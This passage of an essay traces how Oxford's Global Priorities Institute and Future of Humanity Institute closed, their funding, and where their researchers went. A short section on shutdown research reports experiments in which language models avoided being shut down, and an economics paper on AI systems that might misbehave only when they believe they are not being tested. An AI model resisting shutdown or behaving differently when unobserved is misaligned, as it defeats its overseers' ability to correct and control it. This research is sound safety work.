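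## How GPI ended, 2022 to 2025

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was still growing when its philosophers did much of this work. In January 2022, it reported that it had 15 full-time researchers, after expanding continuously since 2018. It had recruited in the autumn of 2020, around when FHI lost the right to hire. Three more philosophers, including Wilkinson and Bales, arrived between August 2021 and January 2022.

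GPI's staff feared that their research might become too "ivory-tower", following academics' concerns and losing touch with people deciding where to give money or effort. This was almost the opposite of the worry at FHI. They planned to speak at more effective altruism events and to publish short, readable summaries of their papers. They also admitted that they had no good measure of their progress. They counted papers without regard to quality or importance, and a project to design a better measure stopped when the research manager resigned.

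### A new director and a wider agenda

Greaves stepped down as director in 2022. According to *Hilary Greaves' home page*, she remained a professor of philosophy at Oxford and spent part of the following academic year as a visiting professor in Stockholm. Eva Vivalt, an economist, took leave from the University of Toronto to replace her and arrived around the start of 2023.

Vivalt's *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* (April 2023) listed what she wanted GPI to do more of. GPI's economists had worked mainly on theory, and she wanted them to use data to test hypotheses as well, for example about how to get officials to make better use of evidence. She also hoped to expand into psychology, find useful questions about AI, build a network of economists at other universities and give young researchers more help with their careers.

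Decision-making under uncertainty came first on her list, though her reasons differed from the philosophers'. In the early 2010s she had collected estimates of the effects of bed nets, deworming drugs and cash transfers, expecting to find out which worked best. The results varied so much that she could not tell. Development is one of the better-studied areas of policy, so she reasoned that effects must be even harder to predict in areas with less evidence, where people still have to make decisions.

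GPI hired a few people in psychology and AI over the next two years. On 29 November 2024 it replaced its single agenda for philosophy and economics with separate research agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology, announced in *New Global Priorities Institute research agendas* (2024). The philosophy agenda had four parts: the long-term future, minds and wellbeing (including those of animals and digital minds), advanced AI, and general questions about setting priorities. Researchers no longer had to justify work on decision theory mainly through charitable giving. The agenda included severe uncertainty under both the long-term future and general priorities, and its AI part covered work like Thornley's.

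One reader of the announcement wondered how GPI could afford to broaden its scope. She pointed out that Open Philanthropy had made GPI a large grant roughly every six months between August 2022 and October 2023 but had listed none since. GPI had also not run its fellowship for doctoral students that year, and she had the impression that it had stopped hiring postdoctoral researchers.

Vivalt answered on 1 December. She wrote that she had resigned for personal reasons and that Bales would be acting director "in the interim". She agreed that "the funding environment is not as free as it was previously" and thought this called for "some recalibration", but she called the reader's picture misleading. She wrote that Open Philanthropy was not GPI's only funder, that its grants could pay for work many years ahead, and that the dates on its website did not match the dates when GPI applied for or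 received money.

GPI had skipped the fellowship because running it took a great deal of researchers' time in one part of the year and most of the benefit came from a few outstanding participants, not to save money. Doctoral students in economics often take six years to finish, so GPI could run the programme less often and still reach most of the promising ones. Vivalt did not comment on the supposed halt to postdoctoral hiring, but her silence does not confirm it, because she had said that she would not correct every inaccuracy. The reader accepted the correction and amended her comment.

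### The money

Open Philanthropy recorded six awards to GPI, worth $17.6 million in total:

| Date | Amount | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 (increased August 2019) | $3,112,969 | General support over five years |
| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | General support, mainly for more research fellows |
| 2021 | $3,333,997 | General support over four years |
| August 2022 | $2,296,001 | General support |
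| February 2023 | $2,506,291 | Operational costs |
| October 2023 | $3,078,461 (£2,395,000) | Operational costs |

The 2021 award shows why Vivalt warned against reading too much into the dates. Open Philanthropy gave £2,391,333 over four years, or just under £600,000 a year, so GPI could still have had plenty to spend in a year without a new grant. The grant periods also suggest when the money might have run short. The first grant's five years were over by early 2023, and the 2021 grant's four years would have ended in 2025, the year GPI closed. By November 2025 the funder's records still showed no grants to GPI after October 2023.

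Open Philanthropy had paid the 2020 and 2021 grants through the University, but it sent all of the February 2023 grant through Effective Ventures, a British charity that housed several effective altruism projects. It split the October 2023 grant between Effective Ventures and the University. A month later, the charity's trustees decided to turn all its projects into independent organisations and eventually wind down the charity, as they explained in Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023). They expected the process to take one to two years.

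Losing this channel would have inconvenienced GPI but should not have forced it to close. GPI belonged to the University and was not one of the projects that the charity had to spin out. A willing funder could have paid the University instead, as Open Philanthropy had done before.

Much less is known about GPI's other donors. Luke Ding and Shamil Chandaria together promised at least £2 million when the institute opened, and the University of Oxford said at the time that Chandaria's £1 million would help ensure its long-term stability. Effective Ventures wrote that it had sometimes made grants to FHI and GPI together with its own donors, but did not give amounts.

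At the exchange rate Open Philanthropy used in 2018, the two private commitments come to about $2.6 million, so Open Philanthropy supplied roughly 87% of the money that can be counted from these records. Its true share was probably lower, because any gifts missing from the records would reduce it. Vivalt was right that GPI had more than one funder, but she did not say how much the others gave, or whether they could have kept the institute open if Open Philanthropy had stopped funding it.

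### The closure

GPI gave little outward sign that it was about to close. In May 2025, *EA Organization Updates* (2025) invited the public to GPI's annual memorial lectures. GPI closed at the end of July, less than eight months after Vivalt announced her resignation.

The Global Priorities Institute said on its closing page that it had held 20 academic workshops and run a training programme whose alumni went on to 14 places at universities including Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics. Readers could leave an email address in case anyone started a project to continue the institute's mission. The staff did not explain why the institute was closing, whereas FHI's closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down*, had attributed its closure to "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty.

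The University, the Faculty, Open Philanthropy and GPI's former staff have given no known public explanation for GPI's closure. In its accounts for the year to June 2025, Effective Ventures (2025) noted only that both FHI and GPI had "ceased operations". The University did give Cherwell a statement about FHI, though it was vague. Minutes of Faculty meetings might contain a reason for closing GPI, but for now any explanation has to be inferred from the events that preceded the closure.

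A shortage of money is the easiest explanation to support. Vivalt had said that funding was tighter, the largest known donor had recorded no new grant for 21 months, and a four-year grant was due to end. GPI's researchers were on grant-funded contracts, so a director who could not promise them further work would have to start winding the institute down well before the money ran out. But nobody has said that Open Philanthropy refused to renew its support, or even that GPI asked for a renewal.

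If Open Philanthropy did lose interest, its reasons are also unknown. It filed the grants up to 2021 under "Other Areas" and said the last of them was meant to build a larger community of researchers on humanity's long-run future. It filed the grants from 2022 onward under global catastrophic risks. A funder concerned mainly with catastrophes might have been less keen to pay for research on population growth or the minds of animals. But Open Philanthropy could equally have just been tidying its categories, and it made three of the six grants after the change.

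The lack of a permanent director may have made it harder to persuade donors to commit money for several years, because an acting director is in a weak position to make promises about years when somebody else will be in charge. Vivalt's phrase "in the interim" suggests that she expected GPI to appoint a successor. There is no public record of a search, so it is unclear whether GPI failed to find a successor or decided to close before it began looking.

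GPI's leaders may also have decided that the institute had done its job. Vivalt thought that researchers elsewhere would do most of the future work in the field, and she regarded this as a sign of success. She explained that GPI had written its new research agendas mainly for outsiders, and that a purely internal plan would have taken much less effort. The agendas are therefore consistent with a planned closure, since outsiders could still use them afterwards, though GPI may not have written them with closure in mind.

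Finally, the Faculty or the University might have withdrawn its consent, as the Faculty did with FHI, but there is less evidence for this than for a shortage of money. No former member of GPI has publicly described a freeze or a quarrel with the Faculty, and the institute was able to hire under both of its permanent directors.

### Comparing the two closures

GPI closed 15 months after FHI, but the two institutes seem to have had opposite problems. FHI had millions of pounds but was not allowed to hire anyone. GPI could hire, but by the end of 2024 its director was saying that funding had become tighter.

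GPI's work looked like academic philosophy, and its researchers published in the leading journals *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. GPI closed anyway, which suggests that this kind of work was not enough to keep an institute open at Oxford. The comparison is therefore most useful for judging the claim that FHI suffered because its work did not look like academic philosophy.

GPI's publications may still have led the Faculty to trust it and treat it better than FHI, which was frozen. But GPI was also smaller, hired mostly philosophers and economists, and had a director who already held a post in the Faculty and knew how it worked. Any of these could have made its appointments easier to approve.

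Bostrom says the University told him that the reason for closing FHI was administrative capacity. That does not easily explain GPI's closure, because an office struggling to manage two institutes should have found it easier to manage one. The explanation may be correct for FHI, but then GPI probably closed for some other reason.

Former colleagues of Bostrom have said publicly that he neglected the Faculty while running FHI. GPI evidently closed without such neglect by its director, or at least without former colleagues publicly alleging it. GPI's closure does not establish whether Bostrom's conduct contributed to FHI's closure.

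It is hard to rule out that Oxford wanted to distance itself from effective altruism after FTX collapsed. Both institutes had close ties to the movement, shared Trajan House with some of its organisations and took money from its largest funder, and both closed after the collapse. But Oxford was probably not in a hurry to end the association, because Vivalt became director of GPI within months of the collapse and the institute then spent about two years hiring and expanding into new subjects. The university may instead have been content to wait for grants and contracts to expire.

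The 15-month gap is a poor measure of which institute was better suited to Oxford. Their lifespans don't show that FHI's unconventional way of operating was safer, either. FHI lasted nineteen years and GPI about seven and a half, but for most of its life FHI was small and had support from James Martin's school at Oxford.

Two institutes are too few to separate these causes. They differed in size, subject, leadership and reputation with philosophers, so it is unclear which difference explains why only one of them had its hiring frozen. They also shared a Faculty, main funder and building, any of which could have caused both closures. But the closures may have had no common cause. If each institute had a one in four chance of closing in a given period for unrelated reasons, both would close in that period one time in sixteen. The cases were also not fully independent, since FHI's closure could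 have discouraged GPI's donors or made its staff look for safer jobs.

More cases would help, particularly of institutes that stayed open. When GPI was founded, the University grouped it and FHI with the Oxford Uehiro Centre, which had also grown out of the Faculty. Comparing the three centres' contracts, donors and dealings with the Faculty could show whether FHI and GPI were unusually exposed, but it would not reveal who decided to close GPI, or when.

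## Where the researchers went

Most of GPI's philosophers stayed in universities. Of ten who worked there on decision theory, artificial agents or moral uncertainty (how to act when unsure which moral theory is right), eight have university posts, according to the latest evidence. Four of those posts are permanent or of a type that usually becomes permanent. Of nine FHI researchers, one was working at a university in November 2024, one had co-founded a company and one had joined a new research centre. The employers of the other six are unconfirmed.

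### People who had already left

The counts below leave out some well-known alumni who left long before either institute closed, because their careers are little evidence of the effects of closure. One is Jan Leike, who spent time at FHI and then helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. He later led alignment research at OpenAI and, as Ough reported in November 2024, moved to its rival Anthropic. The others are the researchers who left together in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI.

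Two of the nine FHI researchers also left before the institute closed. Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021, and Jan Kulveit left in 2023. Kulveit's departure is hard to classify because FHI was still open but had been under the hiring freeze for more than two years. Ough gives the year he left but not the reason.

At GPI, Hilary Greaves stepped down as director in 2022 and remained a professor at Oxford. Christian Tarsney left in September of that year. According to his CV (Tarsney, 2025), he had been a research fellow for four years and had spent five months as acting director, covering for parental leave. He went to the University of Texas at Austin for nearly three years, then became an assistant professor at the University of Toronto in August 2025, the month after GPI closed.

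David Thorstad and Jacob Barrett had also left. The Global Priorities Institute's *Our team*, an undated staff list from late in the institute's life, already describes both as assistant professors at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. Assistant professors in North America are normally considered for tenure, a permanent appointment, after several years. The counts therefore include these posts as permanent, although some people are denied tenure.

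While he was at Texas, Tarsney won two grants from Open Philanthropy. In September 2024 it awarded him $278,562 over two years for research and professional development in the philosophy of AI. In October it awarded $885,000 to a project on how AI systems act and make decisions, which he co-led with Brad Knox. Open Philanthropy had recorded no new grant to GPI for about a year by then, but it was evidently still willing to fund a philosopher from GPI to study artificial agents at another institution.

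### The philosophers who stayed at GPI

The other six were still on GPI's staff when it made that late list, though one or two may have left shortly before the institute closed.

Andreas Mogensen moved to the London School of Economics (LSE), where he is an associate professorial research fellow and leads a new research group, according to LSE's *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)*, a job advertisement from autumn 2026. The University of Oxford's *Andreas Mogensen* lists him as an associate professor there from 2015 to 2021 and a tutorial fellow of Jesus College until 2019, when he moved to GPI. These more conventional posts normally become permanent, so he may have given up some job security by working at the institute.

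Teruji Thomas is a senior research fellow in philosophy at Oxford. His website (Thomas) mentions a graduate class he taught with Greaves in spring 2025, so he updated it either shortly before GPI closed or afterwards. The University of Oxford's page on him (*Teruji Thomas*) gives 2018 as the start of his fellowship and no end date. His current subjects include fanaticism and anthropic reasoning, and he is the only one of the nineteen researchers known to be working on the latter now.

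Hayden Wilkinson is a lecturer at the University of Western Australia. He says on his website that he was at GPI "until recently" and works mainly on ethics and decision theory. He does not say whether his lectureship is permanent or fixed-term.

Elliott Thornley became a postdoctoral associate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to the Future of Life Institute's page about him. He is still working on the shutdown problem, and his forum page, Thornley, lists posts from 2026 on training AI systems and on whether the case for AI safety depends on tiny probabilities.

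The current posts of William MacAskill and Adam Bales are unconfirmed. Reuben College's page *Adam Bales* lists him as assistant director of the Global Priorities Institute, but that job must have ended by the time the institute closed.

| Name | Work at GPI | Latest known post | Employer | Still publishing on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves | Moral uncertainty; acting with little idea of the consequences | Professor, Oxford | University, permanent | Yes, to 2024 |
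| Tarsney | Tiny probabilities | Assistant professor, Toronto | University, counted as permanent | Yes |
| Thorstad | Deep uncertainty; criticism of AI risk arguments | Assistant professor, Vanderbilt | University, counted as permanent | Yes |
| Barrett | Moral uncertainty | Assistant professor, Vanderbilt | University, counted as permanent | Yes, to 2024 |
| Mogensen | Deep uncertainty | Research fellow, LSE | University, term unconfirmed | Yes, to 2024 |
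| Thomas | Tiny probabilities; anthropics | Senior research fellow, Oxford | University, term unconfirmed | Yes |
| Wilkinson | Fanaticism | Lecturer, Western Australia | University, term unconfirmed | Yes |
| Thornley | Shutdown problem | Postdoctoral associate, MIT | University, fixed-term | Yes |
| MacAskill | Moral uncertainty; rival decision theories | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes, to 2024 |
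| Bales | Whether AI will maximise expected utility | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Partly: recent papers on other questions about AI |

In the last column, "to 2024" means that the most recent relevant paper on GPI's closing list appeared that year. The person may still be working in the area, since academic papers often take years to appear. Greaves and Tarsney are both due to speak at the *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, which PhilEvents lists for 16 and 17 December 2026.

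In his last year at GPI, Tarsney taught an Oxford graduate seminar on risks with tiny probabilities and enormous stakes. He now has a permanent post at Toronto, but the courses he listed for his first year there were in political philosophy, bioethics and the ethics of AI. He still writes about such risks. He has a contract with Cambridge University Press for a short book on them, and two of his recent papers on the topic have gone to leading journals.

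### The FHI researchers

Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg, Toby Ord and Lewis Hammond stayed at FHI until its last months. It is unclear when Stuart Armstrong, Eric Drexler and Owain Evans left, so the closure may not be why they left.

Ough's article, the main source for where the researchers went, describes their situation in November 2024, seven months after FHI closed. Armstrong was the co-founder and chief mathematician of a start-up trying to develop safe AI. Sandberg had joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research and was about to publish a large book on the physical limits of what civilisations can achieve. Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, was still working on AI governance and strategy. Bostrom was publicising *Deep Utopia*, a book about life after a successful transition to superintelligent AI, and planned to write shorter pieces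 from then on because he thought there was little time left.

Ord stayed at Oxford, where he was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. He continued FHI's work, as the University had said researchers elsewhere in Oxford probably would, but he was not working on decision theory.

| Name | Work at FHI | Latest known post | Employer | Still publishing on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Anthropics; goals of intelligent machines | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 2024 book on a related subject |
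| Armstrong | Anthropics; interruptible agents | Chief mathematician of a start-up (2024) | Company | Working on safe AI in 2024; anthropics unconfirmed |
| Sandberg | Anthropic shadow; catastrophic risk | Mimir Center (2024) | Research centre | Unconfirmed; 2024 book project on another subject |
| Ord | Existential risk; moral uncertainty | Oxford Martin School (2024) | University, term unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
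| Drexler | AI governance and strategy | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Still working on it in 2024 |
| Evans | AI alignment and truthfulness | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Hammond | AI research | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Kulveit | Forecasting Covid-19 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Cotton-Barratt | Moral uncertainty; training young researchers | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes, to 2023 |

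Cotton-Barratt's last known contribution was a paper with Greaves that treats moral uncertainty as a bargaining problem. It appeared in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2023, two years after he left FHI.

### Comparing the two groups

| Employer | FHI | GPI |
|---|---|---|
| University, permanent or counted as permanent | 0 | 4 |
| University, fixed-term | 0 | 1 |
| University, term unconfirmed | 1 | 3 |
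| Research centre | 1 | 0 |
| Company | 1 | 0 |
| Unconfirmed | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 10 |

None of the nineteen is confirmed to work for a non-profit, unless the Mimir Center counts as one. Some of those whose employers are unconfirmed may well work for non-profits.

Eight of the ten GPI researchers in the table appear to have stayed in universities, compared with one of the nine from FHI. Because of gaps in the evidence, the true difference could be a good deal smaller. But FHI's share would come close to GPI's only if at least six of the seven people in its "research centre" and "unconfirmed" rows had university posts. That seems unlikely, because universities usually publish staff lists, which makes academics easier to trace than people who work elsewhere.

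All four people from GPI in the "permanent" row had left its staff or stepped down as director before it closed. Of the six who stayed until near the end, four have university posts, but only Wilkinson's is a kind that is usually permanent. Anyone who won a permanent job elsewhere had a good reason to leave GPI, so those who remained in 2025 were mostly people who had not found such a job or did not want one. The difference therefore does not show that leaving early was the better strategy.

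Greaves should perhaps not count, since she was a professor at Oxford both while she ran GPI and after she stepped down. Without her, the figure for GPI is seven out of nine.

### Did journal papers make the difference?

The obvious explanation is that GPI's philosophers had published the kind of work that philosophy departments reward when they hire. The institute's *History of GPI* offers some evidence for this. It lists 27 works under decision theory and ethics. Staff wrote or co-wrote 21 of them, and 15 of those 21 had appeared or were due to appear in journals, including some of the most selective.

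GPI's philosophers had the qualifications for academic jobs, but the number of papers they published does not explain who got permanent ones. Mogensen has twelve journal articles under the list's philosophy headings, Wilkinson has seven, and Thomas, Thorstad and Bales have five each. MacAskill and Tarsney have four each, Greaves three, Thornley two and Barrett one. The four people in permanent posts average about three articles, and the other six almost six. Mogensen, who has the most, is a research fellow, while Barrett, who has the fewest, is an assistant professor in philosophy and political science.

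These totals are a crude measure because the list leaves out most of what some people have written. Tarsney's CV contains 19 peer-reviewed articles, nearly five times as many as appear under his name in the philosophy section of GPI's list. Thornley's experiment with agents on a grid is listed under a conference, but it later appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, according to the bibliography in Thorstad. A hiring committee would also consider teaching, references and whether the candidate's subject filled a gap.

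Some of FHI's researchers had also published in philosophy journals. Ord published a paper on moral uncertainty with MacAskill in *Noûs* in 2020, and *Philosophical Quarterly* published Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. Ord is the only member of the FHI group with a confirmed university post, which fits the explanation that publishing in philosophy journals helped researchers get them, but a single case is weak support. Armstrong had published at a respected machine learning conference, which would help with university jobs in computer science as well as jobs in industry, and he went into business.

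The researchers' fields probably mattered at least as much. The ten people from GPI all worked there as philosophers, and universities are almost the only employers that pay people to write about Newcomb's problem. FHI's group included an engineer, two mathematicians and several AI specialists, who had more job options. A mathematician who wants to make AI safe, for example, can start a company, as Armstrong did, or join one.

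The two institutes also attracted different people. FHI's freedom from ordinary academic duties would have appealed most to people who disliked those duties. Some of them might not have applied for a lectureship even if they had been likely to get one.

### The limits of the count

Nineteen people are too few for precise percentages, and a single move changes either institute's share by at least ten points. The sample also favours people whose work on decision theory, anthropics or agents is well known, who probably find it easier to get jobs. FHI alone had about 40 staff at its peak. GPI's late staff list includes philosophers outside the sample, such as Tomi Francis, Bradford Saad and Timothy Williamson, as well as economists and psychologists, and their careers may have gone differently.

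The evidence also dates from different times after the closures, seven months for FHI and well over a year for some of the GPI evidence. Some people have probably changed jobs since, and at least one of the university posts in the table will end.

It is also not known what these researchers would have done if the institutes had stayed open. Tarsney, Thorstad and Barrett all left GPI for other universities while it was still operating, so Wilkinson might have gone to Australia anyway. Thornley's postdoctoral post at GPI would have ended eventually. Estimating how much the closures changed would require comparing these careers with those of similar researchers whose institutes survived.

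## Which lines of research have university posts in 2026

In autumn 2026 the London School of Economics announced the Global Priorities Research Group, the closest thing GPI has to a successor. Two philosophers from GPI, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, lead it. LSE's philosophy department received $5.3 million for the group from Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, according to Weinberg's *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* (2026).

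Good Ventures has long supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy gives away, so the new group depends on much the same source as GPI did. News of the gift came less than fifteen months after GPI closed. This suggests that GPI's main funder had not lost all interest in the field, though it may have wanted a smaller group, a different university or more attention to AI.

### The group at LSE

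In its job advertisement, LSE describes the group's mission as philosophical research that helps people identify the world's most pressing problems, choose between them and deal with them. The group will focus particularly on what follows from caring about everyone's wellbeing impartially, which is close to how Greaves described GPI's purpose. Weinberg reports that the group's main focus will be transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. It will also study how to weigh the interests of humans, animals and perhaps artificial minds, and do foundational work on "value and rational choice", which would include decision theory.

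The group is hiring two postdoctoral researchers for four years each, ideally from September 2027. They will spend at least half their time on the group's agenda, which they will help to set. The advertisement lists the ability to do research on AI as "desirable but not essential", so a specialist in fanaticism or Newcomb's problem could apply. Until the two arrive, Mogensen and Thomas are the only confirmed members. Weinberg lists Thomas as affiliated with both Oxford and LSE.

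Two postdocs at the top of the advertised pay scale would together earn about £400,000 over four years, roughly a tenth of the gift. Pensions, overheads and the leaders' salaries will cost a good deal more, but there may be enough left for the group to grow.

| | GPI when it opened | LSE group |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | About £4 million ($5.2 million at the 2018 rate) | $5.3 million |
| Early-career research posts | Three | Two |
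| Disciplines | Philosophy and economics, later psychology | Philosophy |
| Host | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | LSE's Centre for Philosophy of Natural and Social Science |

GPI and LSE's group started with almost the same amount in dollars, although inflation has made the LSE gift worth less. GPI then raised much more and had 15 full-time researchers within four years. LSE's group would need further gifts to reach that size. It has announced no posts for economists or psychologists, and nothing like GPI's summer fellowship or training programme for future doctoral students. It also shares GPI's main weakness, since its postdocs are on fixed-term contracts and it has only one known donor.

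Mogensen is organising the group's first London workshop, at LSE on 16 and 17 December 2026. PhilEvents lists eight speakers, six of whom also appear on the final publication list of the Global Priorities Institute, so the institute's network is evidently still active. Greaves and Tarsney worked there, and Jonathan Birch, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, Harry Lloyd and Jeff Sebo wrote papers with its staff or for its working paper series.

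The workshop will cover transformative AI, the effects of our actions on different kinds of minds, and foundational questions about setting priorities. Birch, Sebo and another speaker, Heather Browning, are best known for their work on animal and artificial minds, so decision theory may take up little of the two days.

### Anthropics

Researchers in several disciplines wrote about anthropics in 2025 and 2026, but no university group is known to specialise in it. The most ambitious recent paper is *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* by Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), from a statistics department in Auckland and an astronomy institute in Sydney. They wanted to know what we can infer from life on Earth about life elsewhere, and proposed a rule called Full Indexical Conditioning, which the statistician Radford Neal had briefly mentioned in 2006.

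Under this rule, a reasoner called Alice works out how probable each theory makes two facts together: that somebody with exactly her memories exists, and that, of all observers, she is that one.

Suppose Alice was born in Wales but has spent her whole life in a prison cell. She has read about Wales and the United States and has no idea how many people live in either. The more Welsh people there are, the more likely it is that one of them has exactly her memories, so the first probability rises in proportion to the population of Wales. The second is one divided by the population of both countries together. Multiplying them gives a result proportional to

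population of Wales / (population of Wales + population of the United States)

Alice's birthplace is therefore evidence about the Welsh share of the total, but not direct evidence about the total itself. If she began by treating every possible share as equally likely, her probability that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4. This evidence would matter only if she knew much less than most people do. Astronomers are roughly in that position, because they know of only one inhabited planet.

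The rule avoids the problem of the presumptuous philosopher. A universe with a trillion times as many observers is about a trillion times more likely to contain someone exactly like Alice, as long as such a person is still improbable. But a random pick from its observers is also a trillion times less likely to be her. The two effects cancel, so she has no reason to favour the larger universe.

It does less to remove the Doomsday argument. If the people born so far replace the Welsh in the formula, the formula favours histories in which they make up a large share of everyone who will ever live. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that adopting their rule means accepting the self-sampling assumption. How strongly Alice should then expect an early end depends on her prior beliefs about how that share relates to the total population.

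Brewer and colleagues also argued that the choice of reference class matters less than people think. If Alice counts everyone in the United Kingdom and North America, not just in Wales and the United States, the formula gives the Welsh share of this larger population. That share equals the United Kingdom's share of the larger population multiplied by the Welsh share of the United Kingdom, so the wider class adds another unknown quantity without contradicting the first answer. They concluded that the choice makes no real difference if the class is large enough for the question. Their argument is informal, and they left a full theory for later work.

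They then turned to astronomy. Brewer and colleagues concluded that life could still be very rare, even though it began early in Earth's history. Some scientists take that early start as a sign that life begins easily.

People who study the foundations of quantum mechanics now also work on the Sleeping Beauty problem, and they disagree about it as philosophers do. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) defends the answer that Beauty should give heads a probability of one third, and treats its agreement with Adam Elga as support for his reasoning. Elga argued that after tails, Beauty cannot tell Monday from Tuesday, so she should think them equally likely. If she learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, because the experimenters could just as well toss the coin that evening. All three possible wakings are then equally likely, and only one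 of them follows heads.

*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the answer of a half to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. It starts from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. Critics had used the more popular answer, a third, to cast doubt on that interpretation. The paper rejects four arguments for a third and also rejects causal decision theory as a guide to the puzzle.

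That last step matters to the case for a half. In Armstrong's coupon example, a Beauty who cares about her total winnings and gives heads a probability of a half when she wakes will stick to the plan she made on Sunday only if she follows evidential decision theory. So anyone who defends a half has a strong motive to reject causal decision theory, and needs a reason that does not depend on the puzzle.

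*Sleeping Kelly* (2025) instead has Beauty bet by the Kelly criterion, a rule gamblers and investors use to stake the share of their wealth that makes it grow fastest over many bets. Her strategy is the same whether she plans it on Sunday or works it out when she wakes, and nobody can offer her a set of bets that is certain to lose her money. For Armstrong's coupon, the rule gives the same 67p limit as the Sunday plan, because tails multiplies her wealth twice.

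The employers of the people who wrote these three papers are unconfirmed. People are clearly still working on the puzzle, but it was a standard one before FHI existed and might have attracted the same papers without it. FHI's own contribution was to apply anthropics to catastrophes and to agents that can be copied, and nobody is known to have a university post for either. LSE is the most likely place for such work. Mogensen and Thomas each wrote a GPI working paper on the Doomsday argument, in 2019 and 2021, but the announced plans for their group do not mention the subject.

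### Tiny probabilities and fanaticism

This line of research has the most secure university posts, and former members of GPI hold several of them. Tarsney, at Toronto, published his proposal about background uncertainty, *Expected Value, To a Point*, in *Noûs* in 2025. Wilkinson is at Western Australia. His paper *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, forthcoming in *Ergo*, is about what to do if the range of possible futures is so wide that their expected value is undefined. Thomas continues to work on fanaticism at Oxford and LSE.

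Philosophers outside GPI had joined the debate before the institute closed. Neither Kosonen nor Russell was on GPI's staff, but its publication list includes Kosonen's 2023 working paper on tiny probabilities and the far future, and Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, which *Noûs* published in 2024. Editors of leading journals treat the subject as an ordinary part of philosophy, so a lecturer can work on it without special permission or a special grant.

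The new grant money, by contrast, is mostly for AI. Tarsney is on the core team of Toronto's Artificial Consciousness Initiative, which Weinberg announced alongside the LSE group. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants, is supporting the initiative with a large grant. The philosopher Andrew Y. Lee directs it, and its members will study whether artificial systems could be conscious, what moral status they would have and what risks very capable AI poses. Like LSE, it is hiring postdocs.

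Tarsney can still write about long shots in his own research time, but a new PhD who wants to spend several years on them has few places to apply. The LSE posts are the most obvious option, but she would compete for them with people who study AI, animals and population ethics.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

*The evidentialist's wager* has five authors, of whom only MacAskill was on GPI's staff, so this line of research depended less on Oxford than the others did. Another of the five, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, went on to work at Carnegie Mellon University, where Vincent Conitzer directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. Oesterheld, Conitzer and Emery Cooper wrote the 2024 paper that combines causal decision theory with new rules for forming beliefs.

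Conitzer has worked on Sleeping Beauty for years. In *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, which *Sleeping Kelly* cites, he argued that in a variant of the puzzle, a Beauty who follows evidential decision theory will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose her money, whether she gives heads a probability of a half or a third. His argument directly challenges anyone who combines the answer of a half with evidential decision theory.

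A computer science laboratory has practical reasons to study such cases. Two copies of the same program, given the same input, will make the same choice. If they have to decide whether to cooperate, each could treat its own choice as very good evidence about the other's, much as the altruist in the wager treats hers as evidence about people on distant planets. Researchers can set up this situation in software and see what happens.

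The laboratory is the clearest example of a university group working on this line, and neither Oxford institute founded it. No similar group works on the part of the debate that GPI developed, about what an altruist should do when she is unsure which theory is right. Wilkinson wrote a related working paper in 2022 on whether an evidential theorist can be cautious about risks to the general good, but it is unclear whether any philosopher is still developing the wager itself. Work on Newcomb's problem is less at risk, because philosophy departments teach the problem and would continue to if every institute closed.

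### Shutdown and the preferences of artificial agents

Work on shutdown has spread to the widest range of employers. Thornley brought his proposal about preferences between runs of the same length to MIT, and his collaborators tested it on language models in 2026. Thorstad, at Vanderbilt, published his criticism the same year. Jeremy Schlatter and his colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit, measured how often models avoided shutdown during maths problems. In follow-up work, researchers at Google DeepMind, a company, traced much of this behaviour to unclear instructions.

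Companies and non-profits took up this subject and not the Doomsday argument partly because companies sell AI agents and want them to stop when told to. Experimenters can also count how often a model obeys, whereas no experiment can show whether Sleeping Beauty should say a half or a third.

Fewer people do the theoretical work. Thornley has only a fixed-term post. Adam Bales published two papers on related questions in 2025, one on how several AI risks might combine and the other on whether it would be wrong to create AI systems that serve people willingly. His current employer is unconfirmed.

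Some of this research also borrows from anthropics. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, a 2024 GPI working paper by the economists Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, examines what happens when a developer stops an AI system from remembering whether it has done a task before. The system then can't tell whether it is in a test or doing the real job, much as Beauty in the Sleeping Beauty problem can't tell Monday from Tuesday. If it would misbehave in the real job, it risks revealing this in a test. An economist who had this idea and philosophers who wrote about Sleeping Beauty both worked at GPI.

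### Was it a loss?

Sandberg thinks this kind of contact was one of FHI's most important functions. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), he described the institute as a meeting point where newcomers picked up ideas, problems and "folk knowledge", and where long-serving staff acted as its memory. He thinks people often set up an organisation to do a particular job, and it then becomes important because people meet there. Published papers rarely record which approaches failed or which problem an experienced colleague thinks is ready to solve.

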